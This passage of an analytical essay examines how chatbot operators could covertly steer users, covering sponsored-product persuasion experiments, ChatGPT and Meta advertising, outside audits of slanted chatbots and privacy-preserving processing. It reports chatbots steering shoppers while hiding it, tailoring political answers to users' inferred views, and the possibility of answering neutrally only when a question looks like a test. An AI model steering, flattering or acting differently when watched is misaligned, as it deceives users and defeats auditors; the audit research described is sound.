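Over a longer period, people might come to rely on a familiar chatbot and resist it less. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied the early stages of this in *Tailored to you*. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered the earlier sessions, another had a summary of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated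 use than on personalisation, but personalisation did affect how people responded to advice and how much they shared.

The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not cover politics and cannot show what happens over years. Its result does fit the survey finding that personal information makes a political argument only slightly more persuasive. If habit matters more than a detailed profile, an operator's most useful asset may be that people come back every day. In the basic income experiment, the heaviest users did show a larger effect, but most of the differences between groups of users could have been due to chance.

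The last reply is that small effects can decide close elections, which Velez and colleagues accept. Simon thinks AI is unlikely to shift election results significantly in the near future, but warns in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. A hidden campaign by a large operator could contribute to this even if it changed almost no votes. If the campaign came to light after a narrow result, the losing side would have good reason to suspect that it had decided the election. Nobody could prove that it hadn't, with a range as wide as 40,000 votes one way and 92,500 the other.

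## Can a chatbot steer what people buy?

Hidden political persuasion had little effect partly because few conversations had an opening for it. A shopper who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy has already raised the subject, wants a recommendation and may act on it within minutes, before the effect fades. Most people also care less about a brand of shoe than about a political party.

Conversations about what to buy seem to be common. According to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI estimates that about 20% of ChatGPT queries have direct commercial intent. OpenAI sells advertising, so it has a reason to estimate high, but even 5% would be about ten times the share of Claude conversations that concerned elections or voting in September 2026.

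### An experiment with a book catalogue

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can influence what shoppers choose. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Of the books each person saw, the software randomly marked a fifth as "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

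One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books closest to the request, one of them sponsored.

| Group | People | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
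|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference, since chance could explain the gap between 22.4% and 26.8%. But a chatbot instructed to persuade led about half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book on the search page to choose a sponsored one instead.

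Hidden persuasion was weaker, but it still raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 14 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. In the basic income experiment, eight weeks of hidden remarks shifted a hypothetical vote by about one point. The two outcomes are not directly comparable, but one would expect a larger effect on book choices because every user had asked for advice and the chatbot could use its whole answer to persuade them.

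The five models did not differ significantly in any of the groups. If that holds outside the experiment, an operator would gain little from a slightly better model, and the number of people who shop through its chatbot would matter much more.

### What shoppers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot was persuading them, and 14.6% when it was also hiding the persuasion. Those who noticed bias usually named sponsored books.

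Even with a label on every sponsored book, the score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this could be due to chance, since the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, but they ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one instead of randomly assigning people to the two versions. By contrast, a short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested cut political persuasion by about half. People may see less reason to resist a suggestion about a novel than an argument about politics.

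The chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. When told to persuade, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they included many more warnings about the unsponsored books. Someone who asked for a thriller might get an enthusiastic paragraph linking the sponsored title to a book they had loved, then a flat sentence saying that another thriller "takes a while to get going".

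Outright false claims were rare. The two habits most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were warning people against the alternatives and describing those alternatives briefly. The researchers did not vary these habits, so the association doesn't prove that the habits caused the choices. But an operator could plausibly steer customers without making false statements, and this would be hard to prove from one conversation.

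### How much a free book can show

Participants were not spending their own money, and most did not value the book much. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People are probably easier to steer when choosing something they would give up for a dollar than when choosing a car or a pension.

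About the same share of people kept the book in every group. The researchers took this as a sign that the persuasion had truly convinced people, but it may show only that people who had been steered liked their book no less than the others did. That isn't surprising, because the sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to their request and came from a list of readers' favourites.

The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, 3.2 with the neutral chatbot and 1.2 with the search page. Roughly 35% of people in the persuasion groups had initially kept the book, so about one in seven of those keepers changed their minds.

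The experiment covered one product and one session, and participants had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. In ordinary life they could read reviews or ask a friend, which would weaken the effect. But a real advertiser would target the readers most likely to want its books, whereas the researchers chose sponsored titles at random.

### Recommending a worse deal

Steering does more harm when the sponsored product is worse or costs more. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would promote such a product on a company's behalf, and most did in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time. These tests measured only what the models wrote and involved no real customers deciding whether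 to buy.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work with twelve models and reported that users can defeat the sponsored recommendation with a short request for a table. A table puts the prices side by side, which makes it harder for the model to play down the cheaper option. But few people would think to ask for one unless they already suspected a bias.

A model may also favour an advertiser simply because it has read the advertisement. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written medical cases. When the models read a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug, the share of answers in which they chose that drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. An operator that wants to stop advertisements from influencing its chatbot's answers therefore has to keep them out of the text the model reads, as well as showing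 them in a separate box on the screen.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its rules for advertising on 16 January 2026 and began showing ads to American adults on 9 February. The ads appear below answers on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription that cost $8 a month at launch. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would be separate from answers, clearly labelled, and would not influence what ChatGPT recommends. It also promised never to sell users' data to advertisers and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

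OpenAI chooses an ad by matching it to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation before advertisers' bids compete in an auction. OpenAI therefore already uses software to read private chats and sell things, although it doesn't show the chats to advertisers.

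Users can turn off personalisation, but OpenAI will still choose ads based on the current conversation. Free users can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages a day, and the more expensive subscriptions have no ads. In most of Europe, OpenAI launched the ads without personalisation.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August it was earning at an annualised rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. OpenAI said it reached that rate less than 200 days after the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 by The Information's count.

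How often ChatGPT shows ads varies by topic and by user. LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026) reports that when WIRED asked ChatGPT 500 questions in early 2026, ads followed about 20% of those that opened a new conversation, and questions about travel drew the most ads. Using 91 simulated accounts, researchers found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

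To test persuasion, Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to argue for the sponsored product within its advice. OpenAI's ads are labelled and appear below the answer, so they are closer to what another group in the experiment saw, a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. In that group, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, a modest rise over the 20% expected from random choice. The experiment does not suggest that ChatGPT's present ads triple the sales of whatever they promote.

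The ads do give OpenAI a reliable measure of success, which a political operator would lack. Advertisers can install OpenAI's tracking tools, which report what people do after they click. OpenAI describes these tools as important foundations of its advertising business. It could use the data to learn which ads lead to purchases and choose ads better, in a feedback loop much like the one Rosenberg described. OpenAI says it currently uses this loop only for ads. If it applied the same loop to ChatGPT's answers, it would be training ChatGPT to get people to buy things.

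### Sponsored Agents

In September, OpenAI began testing an ad format closer to the experiment (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Someone who clicks on an ad can explain what they need to a "Sponsored Agent", a chatbot that represents the advertiser, and ask it questions. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that OpenAI labels these conversations and keeps them separate from the user's original ChatGPT conversation. The first test involved selected advertisers in the United States.

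A customer who uses a Sponsored Agent has chosen to talk to a business and has good reason to expect a sales pitch, while the participants in the book experiment thought they were getting help with a whole catalogue. But the labels in that experiment made little difference, so a label on a Sponsored Agent may not protect people much once the conversation has begun. ChatGPT's own answer, which remains available for comparison, is a stronger protection, provided that it is independent.

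### Meta's use of conversations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has instead used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads, posts and videos they see elsewhere on its services, including Facebook and Instagram. The chatbot's advice stays the same. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups or ads for boots.

Users can adjust their ad preferences but cannot opt out, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*. Conversations in WhatsApp affect Meta's other apps only if the user has linked the accounts. Meta introduced the change in "most regions".

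Meta promises not to use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to target ads. A woman who asked Meta AI about a lump under her arm should not see ads for clinics as a result. Meta's announcement applies this exclusion to ads but does not mention recommended posts and videos. The exclusion also leaves out many revealing subjects, such as debt or a failing marriage.

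Longer conversations are now worth more to Meta because they provide more information for choosing ads. Roytburg (2025) reports an expert's worry that the next step will be to design chatbots that keep people talking. This would be subtler manipulation than recommending a sponsored product, and no advertiser would have to pay for a particular answer.

### Could the need for money close the gap?

OpenAI needs far more money than its ads bring in. Internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, after revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. Aesop Academy (2026) gives OpenAI's advertising targets as about $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, but it is an education site and so a weak source for company finances.

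At the August rate, advertising brought in about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. If OpenAI had 2 billion users in 2030, it would need $50 from each to reach the higher target. More ads and higher prices could supply some of that, but persuasion would be tempting. Suppose an advertiser paid $1 every time someone chose its product, and 1,000 shoppers behaved like the people in the book experiment:

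sponsored products listed first = 1,000 × 26.8% × $1 = $268

chatbot told to persuade = 1,000 × 61.2% × $1 = $612

chatbot told to persuade and to hide it = 1,000 × 40.7% × $1 = $407

The change would also be cheap to make, since the researchers produced it with instructions alone.

Critics doubt that companies will keep their promises under this kind of pressure. A University of Sydney publication (2026) argues that advertising creates a structural conflict of interest because it rewards platforms for holding people's attention. It also argues that voluntary restraint by online platforms has repeatedly failed. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* makes a similar case based on the record of earlier technology companies.

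OpenAI's own record gives them some support. Altman once called advertising a "last resort". At the launch in February, the company barred ads near conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Allowing a health company to advertise is different from placing its ad beside a conversation about an illness, and OpenAI still keeps ads out of some conversations about personal hardship or distress.

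OpenAI still promises that ads don't influence answers, and it has good commercial reasons to keep that promise. Its sales of subscriptions and of services to businesses would suffer if people stopped trusting the model. As Digiday notes, its advertising plans also depend on users not feeling that they are being sold to during a conversation. The promise is public and specific, so a former employee or a leaked instruction could show that OpenAI had broken it.

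Users can switch to a rival chatbot. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of ads, sponsored links and unsolicited product placements. This is easier for Anthropic because its consumer audience is much smaller. Google allows ads in some countries inside AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results.

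OpenAI therefore seems more likely to approach the same result gradually than to reverse itself outright. In August, it wrote that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, and one of its advertising executives also used the word "native" in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*. In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad resembles the material around it. An ad that looked like part of the answer could still carry a label, but it would be much closer to the version of the experiment in which 55.5% of people chose the sponsored book.

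## Can outsiders detect a slanted chatbot?

Few shoppers in the book experiment noticed that a chatbot was steering them, but each saw only one conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot the same questions hundreds of times has a better chance of noticing. Researchers do this in audits, questioning a chatbot systematically from outside to measure a slant or a change in its answers.

### How an audit works

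The auditor uses a fixed list of questions, because rewording a question could itself change the answers. Chatbots rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so the auditor asks each question many times to establish a baseline. The auditor repeats the questions later and uses a statistical test to judge whether the answers have changed by more than their usual variation.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot five times in March and five times in April whether a city should cap rents, and scores each answer from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour). The March scores are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the April scores are 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The averages are 4.6 and 6.4, a gap of 1.8 points. If nothing had changed between the two months, all 252 ways of dividing the ten scores into a March group and an April group of five each would have been equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division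 with the months swapped produce a gap that large.

chance of so large a gap if nothing changed = 2 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.8%

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used a permutation test to look for ideological changes in a model without access to its inner workings. GPT-4o wrote five general questions on a subject such as religion. Software turned each of the model's answers into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the average for one round of answers with the average for another. It then repeatedly shuffled the answers between the rounds. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one, the software reported a change.

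Kröger and Barkett tested the method on chatbots whose system prompts they had slanted themselves. In one test, they told the chatbot that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. In a harder test, they told it to believe in a conspiracy theory and to let that belief guide its answers without mentioning it, then asked only about politics in general. They also added a conservative Christian slant to the much longer system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4.

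Across all the tests, the method detected 444 of 454 slanted prompts and raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. It made no mistakes in the 50 comparisons using Grok's prompt, but those involved only one rewritten version.

The method detects any change, and even a harmless typing error in a system prompt can set it off, so someone still has to read the answers. An auditor who checked 100 subjects a day at the 5% threshold would get about five false alarms daily even if nothing had changed. Kröger and Barkett did not test slants introduced through training or search. They also could not test the instruction behind Grok's replies about South Africa, because xAI never published it.

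A chatbot slanted from its first day would pass this kind of test, since its baseline would be slanted too. To detect the slant, an auditor has to compare the chatbot's answers with something else, such as a rival chatbot or public opinion, and people will disagree about which comparison is fair.

### Changes that nobody announced

Real chatbot services change often, so an auditor has to keep testing them. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned chatbots from Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September, through the same websites that ordinary customers use. The chatbots scored 40 actions by recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and rated 15 possible reforms.

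Two identical requests on the same day produced scores that differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between requests made on different days, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. An auditor who overlooked this could mistake the effect of reordering the list for a change in the chatbot.

Three of the services changed during the month. When Mistral moved its users to a new version, the chatbot became less confident and its judgments milder, though users could see little more than a renamed option. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave a different date for the end of its training data. On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it gave a score of zero 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% or less on other days.

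The Opus episode ended on the day Anthropic released the model's successor, and Vasilyev does not know what caused the episode. A political motive seems unlikely, because the scores moved towards zero for all four administrations. If unexplained changes are this common, an auditor who finds one has only weak evidence that anyone intended it.

Auditors also have to start before anything goes wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that researchers usually cannot find out what a chatbot was telling people a month ago, and it recommends daily or weekly monitoring instead of one-off audits. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) did this for a limited time, following twelve models almost daily. According to Vasilyev, it found gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which matched no known update.

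### How Grok's answers changed between releases

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) could compare two releases of Grok because he had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026. Nobody can repeat those conversations, since Grok 3 is no longer available.

Timoneda's main audit, in July, consisted of 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most of the conversations, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political view through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If a system described both sides without choosing one, he counted that as a refusal.

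The systems responded very differently to users' politics. GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers, averaging 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma always refused. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 usually refused, but when it answered, it averaged about 4 with strongly liberal users and almost 0 with strongly conservative ones.

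On climate change, Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, and 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. The other five systems stayed above 9.4 even with strong sceptics.

On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users. Its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives but no longer moved towards liberals, and its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. It also answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 did.

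An ordinary audit would probably have missed this because Grok's average across all users barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72 (counting refusals as a neutral 5). The comparison has weaknesses, since Timoneda had not planned it in advance and only one model scored the answers. But a fall from 9.2 to below 5 for one group of users is too large to dismiss easily.

The change fits Musk's public complaints about Grok's politics, but Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

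### Whom does the chatbot think it is talking to?

If answers depend on the user, an auditor has to decide which user to imitate. Most auditors have sent their questions with no information about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models answer such questions as if a particular kind of person were asking.

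Törnberg and Schimmel gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. Adding one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican lowered that share to between 14% and 43%. When the asker instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%.

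The models seem to have assumed from the start that the asker leaned left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On the 30 most divisive questions, the models expected the asker to want the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. These descriptions fit the models' answers, though a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

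An auditor could therefore report that a chatbot leans left while conservative users are getting conservative answers from it. Some of the shift may have occurred because models treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one. That can't explain all of it, because the answers also changed for Timoneda's scripted users, who never named a party.

The problem is smaller for users who reveal nothing about their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as a student doing homework, a retiree or an ordinary American, and the answers hardly changed. But a chatbot with memory may learn a user's politics over months, and auditors usually switch memory off or open a new chat for each question so that earlier chats don't affect the results. They could easily miss an operator that slanted answers only for users about whom the chatbot had stored certain facts.

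A dishonest operator could also tell its chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question looks like a test. The audits described here did not check for this. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by putting the questions into ordinary conversations, as Timoneda did. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting how much the answers change.

### Testing the model instead of the service

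Timoneda accessed Grok, Claude and GPT-5.5 through their APIs, the connections that companies sell to software developers. An API is cheaper and easier to question automatically than a chatbot's website, but its answers may differ from those the public gets. For example, an audit of the business version of Grok would have missed most of the slant that *The New York Times* measured in the public version.

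For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap was sometimes much larger. In a test of moral disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the person telling the story more often on the website than through the API, a difference of 28 points. The researchers could not confirm that each chatbot's website and API used the same version of the model.

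Search results also differ between the public version and the API. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's product recommendations relied mostly on editorial and review sites in the public version but shifted towards manufacturers' own sites through the API. An auditor who used the API to look for biased search results would therefore be checking a different mix of sites from the one the public version uses.

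Testing the public websites avoids these problems but is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly so that the companies' systems would not flag their questions as an attack. They also warn that the companies' terms of service may forbid automated testing, so an operator may be able to shut out auditors unless the law gives them access.

### Looking for manipulation of an unknown kind

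All of these audits looked for a slant on subjects chosen in advance. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise hidden aims in a chatbot's replies more generally. The models did worse when the researchers did not tell them what kind of manipulation to look for. If manipulation is rare, most of the replies they flag will not be manipulative, for the same reason that most people flagged by a scan for violent users would be harmless. More capable models did not solve the problem.

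This matters for a campaign like the one in the basic income experiment, where the chatbot mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would very probably meet the message at least once:

chance of at least one mention = 1 − 0.966^100 ≈ 97%

A single sentence about a basic income in a conversation about rent looks like ordinary advice. To detect a slant, an auditor would already have to be counting mentions of a basic income, and would have to notice that the chatbot brought it up more often than it used to, or more often than other chatbots do.

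### Users, auditors and staff

Users see the real service, with its memory, search and suggested questions, which auditors struggle to reproduce. There are also a great many users, and they noticed Grok's South Africa replies within hours. But each user sees only their own answers. Timoneda points out that a user who is refused an answer cannot know that the chatbot answered someone else.

Auditors can make that comparison and measure a slant too slight for any one user to notice, but they cannot see who ordered a change and usually cannot tell which part of the service changed.

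An employee with the right access could look up who edited a system prompt, what the training rewarded and which websites the search software favoured. Staff are also the best witnesses to motive, because they may have heard the reasons for these choices. They can still miss a slant that nobody intended, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery, and they may keep quiet out of loyalty, fear or a belief that the slanted answers are right.

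User complaints, audits and internal records are most useful together. Auditors can use a complaint to decide where to look, and their measurements can give an employee or a regulator a reason to examine internal records. Detection still depends largely on chance, since somebody has to notice something odd first.

### Prompts, shared conversations and warning tools

Outsiders could see more if operators published their system prompts, if researchers had samples of real conversations, or if users had software that flagged manipulative tactics.

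| Check | What it could reveal | What it would leave unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | Standing instructions that apply to everyone | Post-training, search rankings, separate filters, and unpublished instructions for particular users |
| Samples of real conversations | Answers, refusals, suggested questions and differences between users | Web pages that the search left out, and the cause of any slant |
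| Tools that flag tactics | Flattery, false urgency and other pressure in a reply | Missing arguments, refusals, biased search results and differences between users |

Published prompts let outsiders follow xAI's edits to Grok's political instructions in July 2025, but they don't reveal every change in a model's behavior. Anthropic also publishes its prompts, and Opus 5 suddenly became more neutral in September even though its prompt had not changed since July.

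Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. In principle, they could check by giving that prompt to the model through the API and comparing its answers with the public chatbot's. The test that Kröger and Barkett adapted was designed to detect whether two services used the same prompt. But the answers might differ even if the operator were honest. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to the API, the average gap in accuracy between the API and the website fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so official ones might work better.

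Real conversations are the best remedy for the problem that Törnberg and Schimmel found, because they would show what ordinary users are told. Researchers can collect them without an operator's help, as Zaman and Garimella did when they obtained complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand paid donors. But collecting conversations raises privacy concerns, and few of them would be relevant. At the rates Anthropic reported for September, a million American conversations would include about 5,100 about elections or voting and only about 100 in which someone asked whom or what to vote for. That might be enough to reveal a general slant, but probably not one aimed at a single state. An operator that chose the sample could also leave out the worst examples.

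In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), software that flags manipulation reduced a chatbot's influence on users' beliefs by 78%. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For about half of them, the software highlighted manipulative phrases and explained the chatbot's aim. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards that aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

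Part of that reduction may have come from a simple notice, shown after the third reply, that the chatbot could be manipulative. Orchinik and Rand tested a similar short warning.

A more serious problem is that the software did not have to detect the chatbot's tactic or aim, because the chatbot wrote both down before each reply and the researchers gave the software these notes. A language model given only the text of the conversation produced labels that agreed with those of two human readers barely more often than chance. The two readers agreed only moderately with each other. The version that works currently needs information from inside the service, which an operator manipulating its users would have no reason to provide.

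## What limits the operator's own power?

In October 2026 OpenAI added locked chats to ChatGPT, which let users hide a conversation from their ordinary history and open it with a four-digit PIN, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The lock would stop a relative who borrowed the woman's phone from reading her question about the lump, but it would not stop OpenAI from reading it.

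Most security measures, such as passwords and encryption, keep strangers out but still require users to trust the operator. WhatsApp's encryption can also keep the company from reading messages, because WhatsApp only has to deliver them. But Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that a chatbot company is a party to the conversation, and its model has to read a question to answer it.

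### Running a model without seeing the text

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people have conversations with Meta AI that the company says it cannot read. It uses Private Processing, a system Meta had built for tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages. The system needs chips from AMD and Nvidia that can seal off part of a server. Software in the sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, works on readable text, but the design keeps even the server's administrators from reading it.

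Suppose the woman asks Incognito Chat about her lump. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe the steps:

1. Her phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay knows who she is but cannot read her message. Meta receives the message without learning who sent it.
2. The chip in Meta's data centre sends her phone a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software, so any change to the program changes the code.
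3. Her phone compares the fingerprint with those of the versions Meta has publicly logged. If it matches none of them, the phone refuses to send her question.
4. If it matches, the phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed area.
5. The model reads the question there, writes an answer and encrypts it. The server then erases both from memory and saves nothing to disk.

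If all of this works, Meta has no log to search, use for advertising or give to the police. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) found in *Mind the Trust Gap* that sealed processing adds a negligible delay once the model is large enough, so speed is not much of an obstacle to using it.

Private Processing also limits Meta's ability to manipulate users. Without names or memory, Meta could not easily give a slanted answer only to voters in one district, and without logs it could not learn which wording had worked. But Meta still trains the model and writes its instructions, and the sealed area would run those instructions even if they were slanted.

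The same technology could help outsiders catch such an instruction. If an operator included the system prompt in the fingerprint and published every version, users' phones could check that the published prompt was the one in use. A slant added in training would be harder to find, because the fingerprint would show that the model had changed but not how.

### What users still have to trust

Users of Incognito Chat have to trust that the chips are sound, that the software has no serious flaws and that Fastly does not secretly cooperate with Meta to identify them. They also have to trust the app on their phone, which Meta writes. Meta could secretly remove the certificate check in an update. Researchers might notice if the update went to everyone, but could easily miss it if it went to only a few people.

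The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Inference system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), explains that the chip took a fingerprint of the software before some settings had loaded. A malicious Meta employee could have used a setting to load a program that copied every message to a secret server, and users' phones would still have accepted the certificate.

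Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into the sealed area once keep using its certificate on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed all the serious flaws and published a reason for leaving each of eight minor ones unfixed. The audits that Christakis and Swire cite predate Incognito Chat, so they are better evidence about the underlying system than about the chatbot.

A harder problem is that Meta keeps the servers in its own buildings. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks, such as tampering with the hardware. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the critic dkg, who also wrote on the subject for the American Civil Liberties Union, considers the foundations shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta.

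That criticism is fair, but tampering with a sealed server is much harder than opening a log. At an ordinary service, an authorised employee can read a chat in seconds. With Private Processing, someone at Meta would have to find a new flaw, attack the hardware or change the app, and would risk leaving evidence that outsiders could find.

### The cost of not looking

An operator that cannot read chats cannot report a dangerous user. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shooting, and the company's staff could have called the police. Meta's staff would not have that chance with Incognito Chat, because they see a chat only if the user reports it. Meta's safety filters, which run inside the sealed area, can still refuse a request or temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around a refusal.

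Filters like these can miss a plan that someone spreads over several conversations, because a system that keeps no record of earlier chats cannot connect them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, explaining that such risks often emerge only over many interactions. She gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another chat, about remote access.

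Christakis and Swire point out that private processing can protect the company as well as the user. Lawsuits against chatbot operators often depend on what the company knew. The Tumbler Ridge families can cite the OpenAI staff's review of the attacker's account. A company that saw nothing would leave the people suing it much less evidence, though they could still argue that it should have known its product was dangerous.

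The public would also lose some information, because Anthropic can count how many conversations concern elections only if it has those conversations. Meta cannot train future models on incognito chats, and people who use them give up images and any memory of earlier sessions. Christakis and Swire suggest that this memory could in principle stay on the user's device.

### Shorter retention, local models and encrypted chatbots

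The simplest alternative is to delete chats sooner. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Until the copy is deleted, the company can read it and a court can order the company to hand it over. Short retention therefore doesn't prevent the operator from searching chats, but it limits how far back a search can go.

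Businesses have obtained better terms than the public. OpenAI offers eligible API customers "zero data retention", under which it keeps neither the question nor the answer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse. People on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans cannot get these terms.

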